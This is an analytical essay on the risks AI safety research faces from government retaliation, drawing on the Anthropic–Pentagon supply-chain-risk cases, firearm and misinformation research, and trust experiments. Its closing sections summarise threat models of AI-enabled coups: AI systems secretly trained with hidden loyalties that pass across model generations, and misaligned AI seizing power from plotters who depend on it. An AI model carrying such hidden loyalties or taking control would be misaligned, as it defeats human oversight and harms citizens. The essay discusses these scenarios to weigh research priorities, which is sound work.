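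Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system. FASCSA also covers someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that a company can manipulate its own product without malice. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority concluded that because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse something the military considered necessary and within the contract.

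Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority agreed Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered material harm, but found "no causal connection" between the two because Hegseth had acted when the contract negotiations failed. The majority also excused the lack of a prior hearing on grounds of urgency, since the Iran war began within days of the dispute. The law firm, which advises contractors, thinks the reasoning could reach very far, so that even a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying its bills might count as a supply chain risk.

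The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision. The rulings are compatible as readings of two differently worded laws, but they conflict on why Hegseth acted, because Lin found that he was punishing speech and the appeals judges found that he wasn't.

The part of the ruling about intentions should worry AI safety more than the part about speech. Much of the field's technical work aims to make models refuse harmful requests, and the majority allowed the department to treat refusals as a hazard. A developer could apply this work with good motives, say nothing in public and still lose its place in the defence market. The ruling permits that outcome but doesn't require it, and the department can choose to tolerate refusals, as it did until 2025.

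### The fight over a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued in the petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

In November a think tank aligned with Trump filed a brief against the rehearing. Foretek (2026) reported that the think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI models pose to the world. A company that says its technology might be catastrophic gives its opponents a reason to argue that an army shouldn't depend on it. Yet the government had already conceded that Claude was no more dangerous than comparable models. A competitor with the same technology and a more optimistic chief executive would have given the think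 tank much less to quote. Safety researchers are exposed to the same tactic because they publish warnings as part of their work. However, the brief shows only that an outside group found such warnings useful, and no court has yet relied on them.

The government filed its own opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, and one day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battle management. His description is much broader than the two exclusions in the court record.

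The full court had not decided by then whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 2 December there was a small sign that it might not. Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, reported that the court had declined to reconsider a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations. Four judges thought that new government disclosures had made the facts of that case out of date, so the refusal may not be much of a guide to Anthropic's chances.

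### OpenAI's choice

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" in every such contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. The work is classified, so outsiders can't easily check whether he was right.

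OpenAI fared better than Anthropic, gaining a customer while Anthropic ended up in two lawsuits. The effect of each choice on surveillance is less clear. If another supplier is available the same day, one company's refusal probably does very little to limit what the state can do. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that backed Anthropic in court, made a related point in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*. He welcomed Lin's ruling but thought it did little about the larger problem, that Congress has left people's privacy to the whims of private companies. On this view, the refusal was valuable mainly because it made the question public. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for that publicity.

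The comparison doesn't show how much a quiet refusal would have harmed Anthropic. In his memo, Amodei blamed the government's hostility partly on Anthropic's failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation. If he was right, some of the damage came from existing hostility, though the clearances and contracts of 2025 suggest that there wasn't much of it then. Separating these causes would require a company that refused the same clause without ever speaking to journalists. There may be no such company, since Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

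The courts' disagreement therefore matters to any group considering whether to oppose military surveillance. If Lin is right about the motive, a group could do so with fairly little risk by keeping its objections private, but if the appeals judges are right, doing that would not have protected Anthropic.

### Losses and gains

The lost contract itself was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of Anthropic's roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue in February. Anthropic said in its prospectus that all its government contracts together made up less than 1% of annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*.

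The greatest threat to Anthropic was Hegseth's ban on dealing with military contractors. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full measures could remove 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions a year replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. The larger figures are Anthropic's own estimates, and it had an incentive to make them large. But they show how a government can greatly increase a penalty on a supplier by driving away its other customers.

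Anthropic also had to litigate in two courts at once. In Washington alone, its lawyers filed an emergency motion, a main brief with a reply, and three supplemental briefs before the judges ruled. Then in June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers until the department relented. The prospectus lists the restrictions alongside the February orders as examples of government action that could hurt the business. This does not establish that the restrictions were retaliation, and nothing in Reuters' account of the prospectus suggests that Anthropic called them that.

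Despite these losses, Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled, from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time of its confidential S-1 filing, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, which Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls the largest sum any company had raised in a listing.

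The revenue figures don't show whether the refusal contributed to this growth. Customers wanted Claude for programming and other work, and some may also have liked the company's stand, but the figures don't separate these reasons. Most of the growth also came while Lin's injunction largely suspended the government's punishment of the company. For that reason, she gave little weight to the government's argument that Anthropic's revenue showed the label had done no harm.

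The outside support is easier to trace to the dispute. On 22 April Anthropic's supporters filed fifteen briefs in the Washington case, and the government's supporters filed one the next day. Anthropic's supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services and a group of Catholic theologians. Few causes in AI policy have drawn such varied support, and that variety is some evidence that opposing surveillance need not tie the field to one party. Many of these supporters had their own reasons, though. Trade associations whose members sell to the government did not want Hegseth to be able to do the same to them, and they might care less if a university laboratory lost a grant.

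The government was not uniformly hostile, either. By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, and White House officials were discussing further collaboration. Trump had dinner with Amodei in the autumn. The commenter on markov's post had warned people in AI safety not to provoke the NSA, but the agency apparently kept working with a company that had publicly refused to help with mass surveillance. Unlike most critics of surveillance, though, Anthropic had something the agency wanted.

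### From a company to a research field

So far there is no evidence that Anthropic's quarrel with the security state damaged all of AI safety, which is what the commenter feared such a quarrel would do. Lin's account of the harm covers Anthropic, its customers, government contractors and their trade associations, and it names no safety charity or university group that lost money or access. The harm spread through commercial ties, so it reached companies that had built Claude into their products, whatever they thought about AI risk.

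Two things come closer to what the commenter had in mind. Hegseth attacked effective altruism by name, which could make officials wary of other organisations connected with it. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies also told the court that the punishment would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. Both are reasons to expect some spillover, but neither is an example of it. Self-censorship would also be very hard to observe, because researchers who drop a project out of caution rarely say so.

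Anthropic's resources make it a poor guide to what a small organisation could survive. A charity that gets 40% of its $2 million budget from a federal grant would lose $800,000 if an official cancelled the grant. It would have no booming business to replace the money and probably couldn't afford lawsuits in two courts. Retaliation would also be harder to prove. Lin could rely on angry posts by the president and a memo that complained about the press, but an official who declines to renew a grant can cite a tight budget and leave no such record.

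A small organisation might also be much less likely to provoke such a response. Anthropic could withhold permission to use a tool that the military already relied on, and had set a precedent that other suppliers might follow. A researcher who publishes a paper on AI and surveillance withholds nothing, and the department can ignore the paper. A typical research group is probably less likely than Anthropic to face retaliation, but would probably lose a larger share of its budget if it did. A group that advises legislators on a ban, or tests models for the government, would be closer to Anthropic's position, because officials would notice if it withdrew its help or if legislators passed the ban.

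## How retaliation has reached other research fields

Anthropic lost contracts and customers, but most research groups have few of either. They depend on grants, data, contacts and their reputation, all of which a powerful actor can damage. This has happened to American researchers who study gun injuries and to those who study online misinformation. The dates and budgets in both cases are on record, and they give some idea of how far the harm spreads beyond the people who caused offence.

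### Four ways to hurt a field

Cutting funding is the most direct way to retaliate. A legislature or agency that pays for research can stop paying, and it rarely has to prove anything against the researchers. Funding cuts are also especially likely to hit projects that gave no offence, because an official can end a whole programme with one decision but would have to read a lot of papers to end only the offending projects.

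Legal process covers lawsuits, investigations, subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify) and, for foreign researchers, visa decisions. It is expensive even for people who win. A committee can demand years of emails in a short letter, and the university must then pay lawyers to review them. The demand usually names a particular group, but messages from anyone who wrote to that group may be handed over too.

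Researchers also need access to data and to officials who will talk to them. A gun researcher may need police records, and an AI safety researcher may need a company's unreleased model. Whoever holds these can often refuse without giving a reason.

Losing public trust can also harm a field, though more slowly. People who stop believing a field's researchers may ignore their advice, or may not mind when a politician cuts the field's budget. Most people can't tell one research group from another, so one group's behaviour could reduce trust in its whole field.

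### Firearm injury research after 1996

In 1993, a team led by the physician Arthur Kellermann linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of homicide there. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, had supported the work. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research*, the National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's leading gun-rights lobby, then sent Kellermann a note saying that it now had a file under his name at its headquarters.

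Congress acted three years later. *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (Schwartz, 2019), a briefing for members of Congress, describes how an early version of the 1997 budget would have taken $2.6 million from the CDC, the amount it had reportedly spent on gun violence research the year before. The final version did not cut the agency's total, but an accompanying report assigned the same $2.6 million to traumatic brain injury. Congress also adopted a clause from Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas that barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Dickey argued that the agency's recommendations showed an "emotional antigun agenda" and amounted to political advocacy at public expense.

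This clause, the Dickey Amendment, doesn't mention research. The criminologist Gary Kleck told KFF Health News that the CDC could still have funded any honest study, and the wording supports him. CDC officials told congressional auditors in 2017 that they had understood the distinction between advocacy and research, contrary to the common explanation that the agency retreated because officials misread the clause as a ban. They said the agency had lost exactly what it spent on gun research and had learned that further cuts were possible if the research continued. Schwartz explains that the instruction about brain injury was not legally binding either. But the CDC could have ignored it only by defying the people who set its budget.

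The auditors' account is more convincing because it explains why clarifications did so little. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama told the CDC and its sister agencies in January 2013 that they could and should study gun violence. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* counts only three later studies explicitly about firearm injury at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. In 2018 Congress acknowledged that the CDC had authority to study the causes of gun violence. One lawmaker called this essentially a repeal of the old restriction, but researchers interviewed for PolitiFact's *Spending bill's gun research line* thought that went too far. Officials who feared another cut needed Congress to offer money, and it did in the 2020 budget. From 2020 to 2022 the CDC and NIH awarded more than $150 million for research on preventing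 firearm injuries, according to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*.

The amount of research the country lost in between is harder to estimate. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* reports that publications rose, then fell for about a decade from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and then rose again. All the disciplines it covers followed this pattern, including the social sciences, where many researchers had other sources of money. The loss of funding could have also discouraged researchers who didn't depend on it. But gun homicides in America also dropped steeply during the 1990s, which may have made the subject seem less urgent to everyone. The loss of funding probably explains part of the fall in publications, but a count of publications can't show how much.

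Staying out of the gun control debate did not protect researchers who relied on CDC funding. The earmark took away the entire sum, so a team that only counted hospital admissions would have lost its money just as Kellermann's did. But the damage had fairly clear limits. Brain injury researchers gained from the earmark, and the National Institute of Justice, part of the Justice Department, continued to fund work on guns. According to *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, criminal justice research mostly concerns deterrence and investigation, while public health research looks more at social conditions. The cut therefore probably changed which questions about guns researchers answered, as well as how many.

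In 2011, Congress extended Dickey's clause to all health agencies, including the NIH. But the NIH told the auditors that it didn't find the clause so limiting, and it kept a broad programme on violence that included firearm safety. The CDC was subject to nearly the same wording, but it had already lost money over guns. This is another reason to think that losing the $2.6 million mattered more than the wording.

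Researchers also lost access to data. From 2003 Congress passed a series of restrictions, known as the Tiahrt Amendments, that stop the federal firearms bureau from disclosing its records of guns that police have recovered and traced, except for law enforcement and national security. Researchers may not have been the target, since the text expressly covers civil lawsuits. Unlike Dickey's clause, which lapses each year unless Congress renews it, the Tiahrt restrictions stay in force until Congress repeals them.

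Dedicated federal funding took 24 years to return. By then the CDC and NIH were awarding roughly $50 million a year, about nineteen times what the CDC had reportedly spent before the amendment, without adjusting for inflation. The field's data and workforce recovered more slowly. According to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*, the long funding gap left records so fragmented that they support only narrow studies. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* questions whether more grants will produce more researchers, since many investigators work alone and new researchers need people to train them.

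The accusation Dickey made in 1996 has also lasted, in much the same form. *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency's Past Anti-gun Advocacy*, published in the NRA's America's 1st Freedom, complained that the CDC had spent more than $8 million on 18 firearm grants in 2020, some of them to researchers with a history of supporting gun control.

### Misinformation research since 2022

The Stanford Internet Observatory began in 2019 with a small team studying the abuse of social media. With partner organisations, it monitored rumours about US elections and the COVID-19 pandemic as they spread, and sometimes reported posts to the platforms. According to the Washington Times, free-speech advocates believed the project had promoted widespread censorship "in the name of combating 'misinformation.'"

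An unwelcome finding was only part of the trigger here. The researchers also seemed to have some influence over what other people could post, the kind of power Ngo thought would provoke resistance, and they had spent an election tracking rumours that mostly favoured one party. As in the firearm case, the opponents had an interest to defend and a complaint about the researchers' conduct, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

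After Republicans won the House in November 2022, the House Judiciary Committee, under Jim Jordan, began investigating the researchers. By June 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory faced two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries, which had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees, according to a Washington Post report quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford Marks a Dangerous Partisan Victory* (2024). Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the founding director had left the previous November and that the research director left in June, after Stanford did not renew her contract. Other members of the eight-person team were looking for new jobs.

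Jackson (2024) reports in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* that Jordan responded, "Free speech wins again!" Stanford denied that outside pressure had closed the Observatory. It said the founding grants would soon run out, that it was looking for new funding, and that some research on misinformation around the 2024 election would continue.

The politician had a motive to claim a victory, and the university had one to avoid admitting defeat. Jackson blames the lawsuits and subpoenas, but he was writing for an outlet that had the departed research director on its board. The accounts are also compatible, because a donor might well hesitate to renew a grant to a group that keeps receiving subpoenas, and legal bills can distract a group from raising money. The evidence doesn't show that any donor did hesitate, though, so legal process is only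 the most likely main cause.

After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the government used funding in this way on a much larger scale. Researchers at the University of California sued over cancelled grants. Higher Ed Dive's *Inside the federal keyword lists that canceled billions in research funding* reports that several agencies admitted in court in July 2026 that they had cut projects that "expressed, or were presumed to express" views the administration disliked, and had relied heavily on keyword searches to find them. Four agencies said they had avoided assessing grants individually. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, took hundreds of terms from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz, including "institutional" and "historically". It also used terms related to misinformation but did not list them.

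Zinshteyn (2026), in *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California research grants*, reports that the University of California alone had over a thousand grants cancelled, and mentions vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19 among the search subjects. Most of the published search terms concern diversity, gender or climate, and the NSF did not match terms to individual grants. The figures therefore don't show how many misinformation projects the NSF ended, or how many researchers lost money because their grants happened to contain a search term.

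Still, this is better evidence for spillover than anything in the Anthropic case. A keyword search can't distinguish a researcher who wants platforms to delete false posts from one who only measures how far they spread. If an agency searched for "AI safety" the same way, it would also find an interpretability project whose members had never written about surveillance.

The government also used immigration law. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans". CNA's *Lawsuit challenges US policy barring visas for social media researchers* reports that in December the State Department banned five Europeans, including a former EU commissioner and the heads of two groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The bans came soon after the EU fined Elon Musk's company X 120 million euros. Also in December, the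 government began to use the policy against lawful permanent residents, who had seemed fairly safe until then.

In March 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which represents academics and advocates, sued to stop this use of immigration policy. KIOS's *Trump is using immigration policy to suppress speech, lawsuit claims* (2026) describes some of the anonymous researchers in the complaint. One studied online harms to children, a subject with little connection to the dispute over election rumours, and left the country out of fear of deportation. The State Department responded that a visa is "a privilege, not a right". The researchers' accounts come from one side of the lawsuit, but the judge thought the disruption was real enough to let the coalition challenge the policy.

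In July 2026 the judge suspended the policy, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. Tagliasacchi and Snyder (2026), in *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, explain that the policy penalised only people who wanted more moderation of online content, or who wanted platforms to share more data with researchers. Tagliasacchi and Snyder had worked at the institute that brought the case, so they could be expected to welcome the ruling, but the judge himself made the point that the policy was one-sided.

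By late 2026 the field had won some time in court but had not recovered. The worst may not be over. Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit* reported in November that researchers were suing to save an NSF office that funds 64% of American social science research. Closing it would hurt many people who have never studied social media. The quarrel over misinformation probably isn't the reason for the plan, though, because the office funds work on many subjects.

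The legal form of retaliation seems to affect how long it lasts. Congress has broad power over spending, and firearm researchers had to wait for it to change its position. Misinformation researchers could argue that officials had punished one viewpoint, and a judge suspended the visa policy about fourteen months after Rubio announced it. But a court order doesn't bring back a team that has dispersed or a researcher who has left the country.

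### What costs a scientist public trust

In both cases, officials acted without waiting for the public to lose faith in the researchers. Loss of trust still matters, because a field is an easier target when voters distrust it. The evidence for this channel is also the strongest, since researchers can test it with randomised experiments.

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran one of the best-known experiments on whether advocacy damages scientists' credibility, published in 2017. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from a recent finding about carbon dioxide to a call for a specific policy. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of Kotcher's colleagues, reports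 that Wilson kept his credibility when he demanded action on climate change, and even when he argued for limiting emissions from coal-fired power stations. He lost credibility only when he supported building more nuclear power stations. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes that loss as slight, and trust in scientists generally hardly changed.

The test was gentle. The researchers chose a weather forecaster because people tend to trust forecasters, and participants thought all his posts were more scientific than political. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in the press release *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to ignore the repercussions of what they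 say.

Kotcher's team suspected that the policy's popularity mattered more than the act of advocating it. Other experiments support this. *Controversy matters* reports that scientists who proposed uncontroversial solutions were generally more credible than those who only gave information. In *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 Dutch people a text about greening gardens. The writer's credibility rose when the text had an advocating tone, but very few people lose money or power when gardens are made greener.

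Endorsing a politician had a much worse effect. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment on 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021. Half read about the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in 2020, and the other half read about its new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement reduced trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. About 23% of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 37% of those who had read about the design.

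Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and the endorsement changed hardly anyone's view of the candidates. It therefore seems to have achieved very little politically while doing considerable harm.

Zhang's experiment also measured spillover directly, which is rare. Trump supporters' trust that American scientists in general were well informed fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and their trust in scientists' impartiality fell by 0.16. These drops were about 15% and 25% as large as those for *Nature*. Zhang warns that the effect may be limited to famous journals, which people treat as representatives of science, and nobody followed the participants to see whether it lasted. An obscure AI safety group would probably do less damage to its field than *Nature* did to science, but one of the field's two or three best-known figures might do about as much.

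Political posts also hurt individual scientists. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) found that 44% of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a side on abortion, climate action, immigration, redistribution or racial equality between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7% of other American users. The researchers then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose political leanings came from real tweets, and repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people. The table gives the results relative to a politically neutral scientist.

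| Scientist's posts | Loss of credibility | Loss of willingness to read their opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

The averages don't show how responses differed by party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally and Republican ones lower, while Republicans somewhat preferred moderate Republicans. The results suggest that strong partisanship lowers ratings much more than a mild leaning does, but they don't mean that a field could safely lean left, because a field that needs votes from both parties can't rely much on an average in which one party's supporters barely object to that leaning.

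A policy statement within a scientist's expertise proposes a measure and supports it with something the scientist has studied. A partisan statement asks people to back a candidate or shows which side the speaker is on. *Nature* could claim relevant expertise when it criticised Trump's handling of a pandemic, but it still lost trust among his supporters after telling readers whom to elect. An AI safety researcher could explain how a police database might help a future dictator and propose limits on it. But if the researcher then urged voters to remove the interior minister, many of the minister's supporters would probably trust the technical part less.

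Staying within their expertise doesn't fully protect researchers. In a separate task, Alabrese and colleagues compared only economists, which held expertise constant. Republicans found an economist less credible just for sharing research that conflicted with their politics, and an openly left-wing signal made this worse. So the audience's existing divisions matter as well as the speaker's restraint. The difference between the Kotcher team's results and those of Zhang is only suggestive, because their experiments used different speakers, subjects and years. A cleaner test would have the same scientist propose a policy in one version and make an endorsement in another.

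*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists* reports that a panel of American adults surveyed from 2023 to 2025 thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed that AI research was causing unintended consequences. But their views of AI scientists were less divided along party lines. Safety researchers might benefit from the worry about unintended consequences if the public can tell them apart from the people building the systems. They have more to lose from polarisation than climate scientists, though, because opinion of climate scientists is already divided by party.

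*Science shouldn't be political* (2026) concludes that scientists should generally avoid political involvement, except in rare cases where science gains more public trust than it loses. This is sensible advice about endorsing candidates, but it is too broad for policy statements. Most of the policy statements in these experiments reduced trust in the speaker little or not at all, and some increased it.

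### The fields that escaped

People who look for cases of retaliation will find the fields that suffered it. Few people write about fields that angered powerful actors without serious harm, because there is little to report when a researcher annoys a ministry and keeps their grant. Suppose that forty fields have seriously angered a government or an industry and that four lost most of their public funding. The risk of such a loss would be one in ten, but someone who had read only about those four might think it close to certain.

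Firearm research includes some of these missing examples. Criminologists went on studying guns with money from the Justice Department, and the NIH kept a programme on violence, but people usually tell the story of the CDC. Cryptography is another example, since its researchers spent decades in conflict with the NSA and the field is still flourishing. A fair estimate of the risk would have to start from all provocations, whether or not punishment followed. For example, it could list every field whose findings an industry publicly attacked in a given decade and check each field's budget ten years later.

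Such a count would still miss some harm, because an agency can quietly leave a topic out of its next call for proposals, and the researchers who would have applied may never learn why. Missing these cases makes retaliation look rarer than it is, while the shortage of stories about unharmed fields makes it look more common. Without the count, nobody can tell which bias is larger. The two cases are therefore much better evidence of where the damage falls after a government decides to punish a field than of how often governments make that decision.

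## What a field loses by staying away

Avoiding a politically risky topic leaves almost no record of what was lost, whereas retaliation leaves evidence such as a cancelled grant, a subpoena or a closed research group. Anyone weighing the two is therefore likely to underestimate the losses from avoidance unless they work out how those losses arise.

### Research that nobody does

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines its title phrase as research that social movements or other civil society groups believe could benefit many people, but that remains unfunded, incomplete or generally ignored. The paper argues that these gaps arise because research is expensive and elites set the agendas of public and private funders, so research tends to follow elite interests. There are exceptions, because funders differ, elites disagree with each other, and some projects need no outside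 money. But researchers who fill such a gap may harm their reputations.

One of their cases is a dispute over chlorine in the Great Lakes region. From the early 1990s, environmental groups argued that industry should give up most uses of chlorine, because so many chlorinated chemicals had proved toxic. Industry and government regulators wanted to judge each substance separately, but there were thousands of them, plus by-products, so the testing could never catch up. Industry had spent decades developing chlorine chemistry and put much less effort into alternatives. A phase-out probably looked unrealistic partly because so few people had done the research that would have made it practical. Something similar could happen with AI. If researchers neglect methods that work without huge central stores of personal data, then ten years from now a legislator who wants to restrict those stores may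 hear that there is no alternative.

A weakness of the definition is that every movement thinks its own subject deserves more research, so calling work on AI and surveillance "undone science" doesn't show that anyone should do it.

Joanna Kempner, one of Frickel's co-authors, had earlier asked researchers what they gave up after a political attack. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner 2008) describes how Representative Patrick Toomey tried in July 2003 to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That October, members of Congress asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants, and a committee employee then mistakenly sent the agency a different list, of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant on it, and cancelled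 none.

Two to three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and surveyed all 162 people involved, of whom 82 replied. About half (51%) said they now removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their grant applications. One said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". About 24% of the sample, including some of the same people, changed more than their wording. Some 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7% had redesigned studies to make them less sensitive. One researcher gave up a study of single people from sexual minorities and turned to married heterosexual couples. Four people changed their careers, including one who left the country and one who left academic research.

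The attack had failed to cut funding, and none of these people had lost a grant, yet about one respondent in six reported abandoning work because of it. A field can evidently lose research to a threat that is never carried out. AI safety could lose research even without a threat, if its members avoid working on surveillance before any official has complained.

Kempner says the study can't establish cause. She had no comparison group, she relied on people's memories, and researchers drop projects for many reasons over three years. The sample could also be skewed in either direction, since three people refused to take part for fear of subpoenas while eight were openly enthusiastic. About 10% of respondents said they were proud to be on the list, and some became more determined to finish their research, though even they censored themselves in some ways. The most common response was to disguise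 the work, and most who did so thought the changes were cosmetic, so the field lost much less than if they had abandoned the subject.

Some politically sensitive research needs access to advanced models and people who know how to examine them. If AI safety researchers avoid it, it may well not get done. A group of lawyers can challenge a government database in court, but it can't easily find out whether an AI system has a hidden loyalty to the person who trained it. The usual reply, that somebody else can do the work and perhaps do it better, is more convincing for campaigning. Civil liberties groups, for instance, have far more experience of opposing state surveillance than AI safety researchers do, which is a good reason for AI safety not to start its own campaign against police cameras.

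### How large the neglected risk might be

A field loses little by staying away from a minor subject. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary by the same writers, calls the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected".

They argue that soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to serve a would-be dictator, and that AI systems able to do their jobs would remove this check. A president might insist that military robots put his orders above the law. The head of an AI company might secretly tell its AI systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation would pass the loyalty on until the army was using systems that answered to him. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, break into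 military networks or find legal weaknesses in a constitution.

The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking, so its conclusions depend on a forecast. It recommends putting safeguards in place before AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup. If safeguards are needed that early, waiting for a politically safer moment could mean starting too late.

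They also argued that the work would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people are doing it. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI takeover and 20 on coups. One more person adds 0.1% to the first group and 5% to the second, fifty times as much. If the problems are equally tractable and coups matter a tenth as much, the newcomer does five times as much good by working on coups. Like the three-factor test, though, this calculation leaves out harm to the rest of the field, and fear of that harm may be one reason so few people work on coups.

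A LessWrong user objected that the "one tenth" assumption could lead to the opposite conclusion, that preventing coups does harm. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. A human takeover would then be a net improvement if it also ended the race to build AI, and so prevented an AI takeover that had a more than 10% chance of happening.

Another participant replied that people plotting a coup would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, because most humans would oppose the plan and couldn't be used to monitor the systems. AI systems with goals of their own could then take over very easily. If they handed power to the plotters instead, AI takeover was probably unlikely anyway, so the coup mostly replaced a future in which nobody took over. The objector was not fully persuaded, because misaligned AI systems might find it convenient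 to keep a human ruler for a while. But the reply does weaken the idea that a coup would save people from AI takeover. One of the report's writers accepted that people should check how each safeguard affects the risk of AI takeover. Several of the proposed safeguards, such as tests for hidden loyalties and better security against tampering with training, reduce both risks.

A state can also use AI against its citizens without a coup. Barez, Friend and colleagues give examples from democracies as well as dictatorships in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*. They report that the Dutch government used a secret system called SyRI to score people for the risk of welfare fraud, and that members of parliament learned about such scoring only through leaks. In Britain, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at protests, and judges reviewed this kind of use only months later.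 Barez and colleagues claim that AI can strengthen authoritarian politics, but they don't claim that AI caused its recent growth.

They counted the papers at three leading machine learning conferences with keywords related to resisting such uses, and concluded that the field gives the subject limited attention. Keyword counts are a rough measure, especially of a sensitive subject, because researchers can easily study something without naming it, as Kempner's respondents show.

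The remedies proposed by the Oxford-led team are mostly ordinary machine learning research. The team wants privacy methods that work for very large models, explanations of automated decisions that a court could rely on, and tools for citizens, such as phone software that scrambles faces. It admits that privacy methods make models less accurate and can't stop a government from requiring cameras, and that face scrambling would start an arms race. But AI safety already does a lot of research on explaining what models do, and it would give up another use for that research if it avoided surveillance completely.

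Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, discussed the same danger in March 2026 in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He points out that East Germany needed one percent of its population to act as informants, in addition to its full-time secret police. AI officials could do that work without leaking documents or refusing illegal orders. He imagines the US tax agency with an AI workforce. Its leaders could order investigations of thousands of political enemies, and each AI auditor might do its job properly because it would see only a tax return and an instruction. A human auditor who reads the news after work may realise what the targets have in common.

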